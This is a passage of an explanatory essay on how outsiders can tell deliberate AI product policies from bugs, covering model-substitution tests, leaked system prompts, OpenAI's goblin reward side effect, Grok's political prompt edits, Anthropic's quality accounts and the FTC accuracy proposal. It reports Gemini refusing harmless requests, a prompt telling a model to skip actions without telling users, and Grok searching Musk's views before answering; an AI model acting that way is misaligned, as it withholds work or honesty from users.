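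David Nesting, a former official at the US government's personnel agency, gave Lotz several harmless explanations for the inconsistency. Questions about elections may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as "too political" that chance decides the response. Gemini and Grok may handle them differently. The site may also reuse stored answers, which are kept for up to two hours, according to the site. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

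These explanations predict different patterns. If chance were the cause, asking repeatedly within a few minutes would produce both answers and refusals. A stored answer would come back word for word and disappear within two hours. Storage can spread a refusal to many users, but it can't create the first one. A new instruction would make refusals start suddenly and continue until somebody removed the instruction, although old stored answers could hide the change for a while.

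A handful of screenshots isn't enough to choose between these patterns. About 25 fresh sessions before a suspected change and 25 after it would usually reveal a rise in refusals from 10% to 50%. The testers would have to vary the wording slightly to avoid stored answers, and use the same set of wordings both times. A clear jump would show when the change happened, but not whether it was made by the White House, the agency that runs the site, Google, xAI or some combination of them. Several changes may also have overlapped, as in the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026.

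### Testing whether it is still the same model

Refusals are easy to count, but a provider can also change a model in ways that can't be detected from a single answer. It might save money by storing the parameters less precisely (quantisation) or by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such changes.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with answers from the original published model. In their main test, they send 25 prompts, collect about ten answers to each from both sides, and count how many positions in two answers contain the same token. The distance between the two groups is

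distance = similarity within the original's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the groups

In an invented example, two answers from the original model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and one answer from each match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the service used the original model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 8, a researcher can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and count how often the distance is at least 8.

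With about 250 answers from each of the two models being compared, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the models Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. One version of Llama 3 8B, offered by Perplexity, differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed every test, as the paper discloses. A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because watermarks and incorrect settings also change the output.

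*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the method less reliable. The test detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider replaced only a random 20% of answers. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce a large distance between two copies of the same model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The researcher generates many answers to the same prompt with the published model and ranks the service's answer among them. If the service is running the published model, every rank should be equally likely. The prompts should look like ordinary use, because a provider that recognised a test could send it to the published model.

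*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate substitution from harmless differences in settings. It uses the published model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the token at position t is under the model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ, and σₜ² is its variance. Most answers from the right model have a z close to 0. Honest providers choose different temperatures, which control how random the output is, and this shifts the z scores of all the answers together. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero. It then counts the answers with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

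If a provider replaces 10% of answers, a test with 200 requests will contain about 20 replacements. API-TAIL detected replacement at this rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request settings, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on any of 26 honest services. Where the researchers compared the two older methods under the same conditions, those methods detected nothing. However, with ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never detected a 10% share of answers from an earlier Qwen model running on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

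All of these tests need a copy of the model the provider claims to use, so they don't work on closed models such as GPT-6. For those, outsiders can only check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. This method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

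Many services don't reveal those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. The model picks the first token over the second with probability σ(d ÷ T), where d is the difference between their scores, T is the temperature and σ is again the S-shaped curve. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time. If an update changes d from 0 to 0.2, the first token's share rises to only 55% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at a temperature of 0.1. A few dozen short answers are therefore enough to detect a change too small to notice in normal use.

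Such a test can show that something changed, but a new system prompt, a software bug or a different model can each trigger it. It can also miss rerouting by subject. API-TAIL's simulations replace answers at random, but a safety filter picks out particular requests. A test based on Wikipedia passages or maths problems could find a service unchanged while every question about viruses went to a weaker model. To learn anything about the student's chatbot, an auditor would have to include questions about viruses in the test and analyse them separately.

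## Leaked instructions and company explanations

Tests on a live service can show that it changed, but they seldom show what changed or why. More direct evidence sometimes becomes public when someone leaks the operator's instructions to the model, or when the company publishes those instructions or explains what went wrong.

In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison published what appears to be its system prompt in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. The prompt includes the instruction "Don't answer homework questions". A student who asked for the poliovirus receptor in study mode might therefore get a hint instead of the answer, "CD155", even if the model could have given it.

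Some instructions also hide their own effects. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the prompts of 88 commercial products and found that 34 contained at least one instruction that worked against users. One told the model not to run automated actions that made no sense to it and not to tell the user, who would then get neither a result nor a refusal.

A genuine system prompt proves that an instruction existed in one version of a product at one time. It doesn't prove that the instruction caused a particular reply, because models don't always follow instructions and the model might have been unable to answer anyway. To establish the cause, someone has to run the same model with and without the instruction. System prompts also rarely give the reason for an instruction. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compares the text of 407 prompts from 62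 companies but leaves open whether the differences change what the products do. It suggests reading prompts as configuration files rather than statements of values, because roughly 58% of the words concern tools and procedures and only about 5% concern safety policy.

Not finding an instruction in a published prompt proves even less. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's published prompts for five Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, mostly because the leaked ones included instructions on tools. Even developers who write their own system prompt may not see everything the model receives. Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date when he used it through OpenAI's API, although he hadn't supplied it. A leaked text that appears to be the hidden prompt contains the date and a default "oververbosity" of 3 on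 a scale from 1 to 10, a setting that could by itself make an answer less detailed.

### Checking whether a leak is genuine

Most developers keep their prompts confidential, as *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes, so outsiders often have to judge whether a text of unknown origin is a real prompt. Models can invent instructions they never received, but these tend to vary between attempts, so several independent copies with identical wording suggest that a prompt is real. Willison trusted the study-mode prompt for this reason. Lin and colleagues compared copies of the same product's prompt from different collections and asked the collections' maintainers how they had obtained the prompts.

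Agreement between collections means little if one copied from another, and most leaks have no second copy to compare. In the study by Patsakis and colleagues, 341 of the 407 files had none. Identical copies can also come from the wrong product. When a user appeared to have obtained the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of xAI's chatbot, Willison pointed out that the chatbot might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search.

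Comparing leaked prompts with officially published ones is a more reliable check. For four of the five Claude models, between 76% and 94% of the five-word sequences in the published prompt also appeared in the leaked one. For Sonnet 4.6 only 38% did, so that leak may be altered, incomplete or from another date. Leaks are also a poor record of how a prompt changed. Anthropic's published prompts changed by about 1,300 to 1,400 words per release on average, while one series of leaked Claude prompts changed by about 15,000. Patsakis and colleagues think the difference arises because the leaks are unreliable.

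The best evidence that leaked instructions are genuine is confirmation by the company or a matching copy in its public code repository. xAI has a repository for Grok's prompts, and OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, its programming tool. The live product may still use different text if somebody forgets to update the public copy.

### The goblin line

In late April 2026, people reading the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 found a line that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". It also banned mention of all other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI had published the file itself, so nobody doubted the line was genuine, but its purpose was unclear.

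Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes guesses about why the line was in the prompt. The words might have been planted to reveal attempts to manipulate the model, though random words would have suited that better. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chat logs and found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently to mean something like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the line. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the researcher Ethan Mollick had inferred from the prompt alone that the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the line, because companies keep prompts short.

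The full explanation came on 29 April in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company had first noticed the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, it looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it:

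(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style, comparing scores for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the answers containing either word, which nobody had intended.

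A third of the mentions still came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked both groups during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, although only Nerdy answers earned the reward. It attributes the spread to later training that reused model-written answers. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics.

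OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees noticed goblins while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added the line to the prompt.

The line was therefore added to correct a side effect of training. If Codex leaves out a goblin because of it, the omission is due to policy, but the habit behind the policy was an accident. Someone with only the prompt could guess this, as Mollick did, but could not have traced the habit to a reward.

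Something else in training could have raised goblin mentions in both groups, and OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained without the reward. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality, which fits a spread through training data but doesn't exclude another cause. Outsiders can test whether the line reduces goblin mentions, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

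### Grok's political instructions

Several of Grok's instructions in 2025 dealt directly with political answers. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and Willison document four episodes in which the chatbot's behaviour caused a scandal or suspicion:

| Month | What Grok did | Instruction involved | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Avoided naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, as a spreader of misinformation | To ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking |
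| May | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other subjects | To give "a specific response on a political topic"; xAI did not release the wording | An "unauthorized modification" |
| July | Praised Hitler | Three lines on bluntness, matching the tone of posts and replying like a human | A code update brought back outdated instructions |
| July | Searched for Musk's opinions before answering | xAI named none | The model reasoned that its answers should match the company's views |

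The February instruction closely matched the missing answer, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. However, removing the instruction did not fully restore the old answers, and Grok's replies stayed milder, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or different search results could explain this.

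xAI gave the exact time of the May change but, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out, no names or technical details. Grok itself told users that its instructions required it to treat "white genocide" as real. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source on this. But xAI's own statement is enough to rule out a malfunction, since it concedes that somebody edited the prompt to produce a political response. The word "unauthorized" only means that the company had not approved the edit.

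The July case shows how a published prompt can mislead. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added public instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered the reaction to the first instruction. When Grok praised Hitler the same day, Willison guessed that the new instructions were responsible. xAI blamed other lines, in an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of those lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and Willison could not find it in the history of the published prompts.

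xAI said that the outdated instructions had been live for 16 hours from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that ablations had identified the three lines. The timing fits other evidence. The 16 hours would have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, which is when, according to Czopek, Grok began to disown its earlier posts. But xAI published no figures from its ablations, and Musk blamed a different part of the system. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk described spending hours on the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

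Both explanations could be right. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that changing the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's approach to safety must have been looser. The code update may have been an accident, but somebody had written the old instructions on purpose.

The fourth episode resembles the goblin case. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI changed the prompt to stop these searches. The new prompt instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Without the company's explanation, a reader might mistake this fix for one embarrassing behavior for a general commitment to independence.

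### Replaying old prompts

The best evidence that Grok's prompts changed its political answers comes from the New York Times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters used Grok's API to ask 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With a July prompt that told it to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left was associated with more violence. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

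Outsiders could run this ablation without access to the model's parameters. It shows that the prompt text could change the answers. However, it depends on having the complete prompts, and xAI's public record lacked at least one line that the company considered important. Chance may also have changed some answers, particularly if the reporters asked each question only a few times.

The evidence of intent is unusually good in this case, because Musk had publicly complained about Grok's answers on political violence and promised a fix. But not all the changes went in the direction he wanted. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

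Researchers who lack the prompts can only compare outputs. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to detect ideological changes from outside and tests it on Grok 4's published prompt. The method seemed to work, but the researchers tested only one altered version of the prompt, rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The audit could not determine whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the Grok 3 tests because that model is no longer available.

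### Google's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse people in historical scenes where they did not belong and refused some requests for pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the product to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players would not see only one ethnicity. The tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

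Showing a range of people was therefore a deliberate policy, while doing so in historical scenes and the extra refusals were side effects. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) nevertheless called the problem a "bug", which obscures the policy behind it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and that "we got it wrong" (Michigan Public, 2024).

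Raghavan's statement that Google's own tuning caused the errors is believable because it is an admission of fault. But Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked, when the refusals increased or what had made the model more cautious, so outsiders could check very little of the explanation.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic explained the complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 in far more detail. In September 2025 it attributed the decline to three bugs. The first, on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others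 noticed nothing.

The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler (a program that prepares code to run on particular chips), sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. The same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed the decline and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

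None of these bugs came from a decision to lower quality. The three causes of the 2026 complaints about Claude Code, however, included a deliberate change. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to make most tasks much faster, although its own tests showed that this made the model slightly less capable. The company explained the change inside the program and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. It has since called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

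The second cause, the bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, came from a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Anthropic had intended it to delete the reasoning only once. Two unrelated internal experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug.

The third was the line that limited the length of replies. The ablation behind the 3% drop is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it isolated the effect of a single line. But the drop appeared on only one of the broader set of tests, and Anthropic gave no margin of error. Running more tests makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the drop. The line also can't have caused complaints made before 16 April.

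In the same post, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." This is defensible if "models" means the trained parameters, which the company had not changed, but misleading if readers take it to cover the product, since Anthropic had knowingly given up some quality for speed. The 2025 denial was narrower and ruled out reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The effort cut doesn't clearly contradict that either, because Anthropic said it made the cut in response to long waits.

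Some users doubted the stated reasons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that "latency" was an excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic's account partly supports the suspicion about cost, but describes the saving as one for users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that resuming a very long session could use up a large part of a customer's allowance. Because the measure lowers costs for both customers and the company, it is not enough to establish which saving mattered more.

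Independent evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for its causes. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit Anthropic's account. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not in the line that Anthropic withdrew, so they may have been separate instructions. Other users complained that Claude Code passes tasks to a cheaper model more often than they expect, which Anthropic's account doesn't cover.

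### What makes an explanation credible

A company that had a bug and a company that had secretly cut quality would both deny cutting quality. The denial is therefore almost worthless as evidence. The general rule is

new odds = old odds × P(statement | explanation true) ÷ P(statement | explanation false)

To use invented numbers, suppose a reader considers a bug and a secret cut equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the company would deny a secret cut 95% of the time after a bug and 90% of the time after a secret cut, its denial raises the odds of a bug only to about 1.06 to 1. Now suppose the company also says that customers on a certain platform were unaffected. It might say this half the time if it were true, but only 5% of the time if it were false, because those customers could expose it. That statement would raise the odds to about 10 to 1. Details that could embarrass the company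 if they were false are therefore stronger evidence than assurances.

Users can check a company's explanation by comparing its dates and version numbers with their own records. Anthropic's 2026 account implies, for example, that someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle for an hour should have seen no decline before 16 April. According to the 2025 account, the first bug affected less than 0.0004% of requests from customers using Claude through Google's cloud. If many of those customers had saved bad answers from the same weeks, that would point to another cause.

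The student could use the same reasoning. If a server bug caused the missing answer about poliovirus, as the chatbot's operator might claim, questions about harmless proteins should have failed just as often on the same days.

A before-and-after measurement helps if the company changed only one thing, as in the Claude Code ablation. Admissions against the company's interest also add weight, since a company has little reason to invent them. They can still be selective, because admitting a small fault may draw attention away from a larger one. By these standards, the explanations differ considerably:

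| Explanation | Dates and versions | Measurements | What outsiders can check | Admission against interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024 | Few | None | Whether matched requests for different groups now work | Google's own tuning caused the errors |
| Grok, May 2025 | Exact time of the change | None | Very little without the wording | Somebody could change the prompt without approval |
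| Grok, July 2025 | Start and duration | Ablations, without figures | Timing of the posts; effect of the three lines | Its own instructions contributed to the posts |
| Claude, September 2025 | Dates, models and platforms | Share of requests affected by the first bug | Differences between platforms; stray characters in saved answers | Its tests missed the decline |
| Goblins, April 2026 | Model versions and months | Several, including the reward's preference | Codex with and without the line | It had rewarded the habit unknowingly |
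| Claude Code, April 2026 | Dates, models and program versions | One 3% drop | Differences by date, setting and idle time | It had accepted lower quality for speed |

Anthropic's two accounts and OpenAI's account of the goblins are the most credible, and xAI's May 2025 statement is the least. But good evidence for one part of an explanation doesn't show that the rest is true. A company can give exact dates for three bugs without mentioning a fourth cause, and details about bugs can't establish what the company "never" does.

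OpenAI also had little to lose by explaining the goblins, and the explanation made its researchers look diligent. An equally detailed account of a political instruction or a hidden cost saving would be more surprising.

### Why companies prefer bugs and critics prefer choices

Companies have an incentive to describe a deliberate choice as a bug. Customers forgive accidents more easily than decisions made against their interests, and a bug is over once someone fixes it. Blaming an individual helps in a similar way. xAI attributed the February instruction to a former OpenAI employee who, it said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. This explanation kept the blame away from Musk and directed some of it at a competitor.

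Critics have the opposite incentive, because a deliberate act makes a better story than an accident and better supports a customer's demand for a refund. Competitors also benefit. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly mocked xAI over the South Africa replies. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggests that Musk personally changed the prompt. It points out that he had a history of demanding changes to his products, and that 3:15 a.m. in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where he was about to land. The time difference shows only that he might have been awake, and the article acknowledges that there is no proof and that employees might have acted on their own to please him.

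When a company blames a bug and a critic blames a choice, they are often describing different steps of the same event. Both accounts can be true, but each is incomplete. In July 2025, a faulty update put Grok's old instructions back into use, but people had chosen the wording of those instructions. In March 2026, Anthropic chose to delete old reasoning from idle sessions, and a programming error made the deletion repeat.

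## Who is held responsible when the causes are confused

If a bug caused a bad answer, the company only has to fix the bug, but if a choice caused it, the company may have to defend, disclose or reverse that choice. Mistaking either cause for the other leaves the wrong people to bear the consequences.

When users mistake a policy for a technical limit, they bear the consequences. They may buy a more powerful model that follows the same rule, or conclude that the answer doesn't exist. A student who gets the reply "I have no information on this" might write in an essay that nobody knows the poliovirus receptor. Whoever made the rule escapes criticism, because people can't object to a rule they don't know exists.

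When people mistake a model's limit or a bug for a policy, the company incurs legal fees and loses customers and staff time. Its users are harmed too, because trying to remove a policy that never existed doesn't fix the limit or bug.

### Meta AI and the Trump shooting

Both mistakes occurred in a dispute over Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, in July 2024. After a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, the chatbot gave some users who asked about the attack a generic reply that it couldn't provide information. In other conversations it denied that the attack had happened. Trump accused Meta and Google of trying to rig the election, and James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, began an inquiry into both companies.

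Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, explained the two responses in a company blog post on 30 July. Meta had programmed the chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting, because chatbots are unreliable on breaking news. The generic reply therefore sounded like an inability but resulted from a policy, which a real limitation had motivated. Kaplan described the denials as hallucinations, false statements that a model generates without anyone intending them.

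This is Meta's own account, but it is plausible. A model trained before the shooting had no record of it, so false denials were to be expected. Critics who called the denials censorship had probably mistaken the model's lack of information for a policy. Users who believed the generic reply made the opposite mistake, which Meta could have prevented by having the chatbot say that the company had switched off answers on the subject.

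### The FTC's proposal

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to treat some undisclosed policies as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the agency to apply its usual test for deception. Under that test, the FTC would have to show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, meaning one that matters to the consumer's decisions.

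The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Consumers therefore expect accuracy. If a company secretly steers its system towards some other aim, consumers get a worse product than they were led to expect. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to distort factual answers to correct supposed "historical injustices".

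Hallucinations that result from technological limits don't count as steering, though a company could still break the law by misstating how often they occur. A company could not defend undisclosed steering by arguing that it wanted to avoid bad publicity or comply with a state law, because its motive is irrelevant.

This division leaves out side effects. OpenAI's reward for a "nerdy" style made its models mention goblins, which was neither a limit of the technology nor a hidden company aim. Much of the political behaviour in matched-prompt studies could have a similar origin. If training a model to be cautious about dangerous topics also makes it cautious about questions on Taiwan, the company designed the training but did not intend that result.

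Disclosure can prevent liability because it changes what consumers expect. According to *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, boilerplate disclosure is unlikely to be enough, and the FTC gives little guidance on what would be. A notice in the terms of service would not prevent liability if the advertising still implied that the system always aims for the most accurate answer.

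### Colorado's law and the status of the proposal

The proposal also targets state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain how section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado, whose AI Act imposed broad duties to prevent discriminatory outcomes. The FTC argues that a developer worried about liability under such a law might alter its model's answers and so deceive its users.

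Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the original rules when the proposal appeared. The state enacted a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. The FTC says the replacement raises similar concerns because developers could still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

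Critics describe the new law very differently, and nothing in their description obliges a company to give a user a false answer. *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a joint comment by the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. In discrimination cases under existing state law, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise supported.

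Even if Colorado required altered outputs, a company could probably comply with both laws by disclosing the alteration. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the FTC's own argument about disclosure allows this. The FTC could reply that such effects are hard to disclose fully, but that is a weaker claim than saying the laws directly conflict.

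The proposal is not binding. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish it and invited comments until 31 July. A month after that deadline, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal. If the FTC adopted it, companies would know how the agency interprets section 5, but courts would decide whether that interpretation is right.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a precedent for how this could fail. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission published principles for an open internet in a policy statement. Three years later it tried to enforce them against Comcast, which had interfered with file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order because the agency had no statutory authority for it. The groups also note that Executive Order 14365 separately calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which would be unnecessary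 if a policy statement could do it.

### Is there a neutral answer to steer away from?

The three groups' main objection is about the idea of accuracy. A base model becomes a useful assistant only through post-training, in which developers must choose which answers to reward, so there is no earlier, neutral version of the assistant that a company could depart from.

This objection is strong for advice, essays and contested judgments but weak for plain facts. CD155 is the right answer to the student's question whatever values went into the model's training. If a developer trained its model to answer "ACE2" instead, an investigator could identify the distortion without knowing what a perfectly neutral chatbot would be like.

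Sayyed proposes a narrower rule on similar grounds. It would cover only verifiable claims, such as claims about whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. It would not cover the quality or viewpoint of advice and creative writing.

Sayyed also criticises a footnote in which the FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content not protected by the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. These refusals may be sensible, but they frustrate a user's aim just as an undisclosed political rule does. The footnote might not cover a biology filter that blocks a schoolbook question about poliovirus, since the question is lawful and has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

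### Free speech and selective enforcement

The three groups argue that a federal standard of accuracy would violate the First Amendment. By the same reasoning, they say, an agency could call a newspaper's undisclosed editorial line deceptive, because newspapers imply that they aim to report the truth, and could require a prominent disclaimer. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgment. Which description fits may depend on the case. The agency is used to dealing with false advertisements, such as one about how a chatbot works, but not with judging the balance of a chatbot's answer on a historical controversy.

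Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, add that the proposal singles out one side's views. The proposal's examples of distortion include "equity" and the correction of historical injustices. They also argue that efforts to reduce bias can make a system more accurate, because training data may reflect past discrimination. For instance, an AI tool trained on a bank's prejudiced loan decisions may misjudge which applicants would repay. Correcting for that prejudice could improve its predictions, although other adjustments for fairness might make them worse.

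The enforcement record gives critics another reason for suspicion. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF list several episodes in which xAI appeared to steer Grok, including the unprompted remarks about "white genocide", and say that neither the FTC nor the Trump administration took action against the company. The Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok had praised Hitler. The administration meanwhile ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Trump called that company "radical left". These decisions had other causes too and don't prove that the FTC would enforce its policy selectively, but they make it easier for a company to believe that it would, and that belief may be enough to change how the company trains its models.

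In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) makes a more empirical criticism, calling the premise of the FTC's proposal speculative and the Oversight Board's study of political refusals data-driven. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerned exaggerated claims that a chatbot could replace customer service staff. According to Sayyed, the main evidence that companies distort facts in training is a single Fox News report about an employee's remarks. The Board measured a pattern but couldn't establish its cause, so its data would not prove the FTC's theory either.

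### The case for the proposal

Users can't inspect a closed model's training, and even researchers struggle to infer a policy from its answers. A company that advertised accuracy while training its model to mislead might go undetected for years. A duty to disclose would place the burden on the company, which knows how it trained the model.

Several commentators support parts of this reasoning. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical matters. The research centre ICLE agrees that the FTC Act generally applies to AI providers, but warns against excessive regulation. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *Public Comment re: Federal Trade Commission Request for Public Comment*, credit the FTC for drawing attention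 to free speech problems in state laws, but worry about federal regulators deciding what is accurate.

Sayyed objects to much of the proposal but endorses its treatment of motive, hidden disclaimers and hallucinations. The rule on motive is particularly useful here because companies often explain an embarrassing policy by citing good intentions, which would not excuse a misleading claim under section 5.

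### What would prove steering

A finding of steering would require evidence about the model and about its customers:
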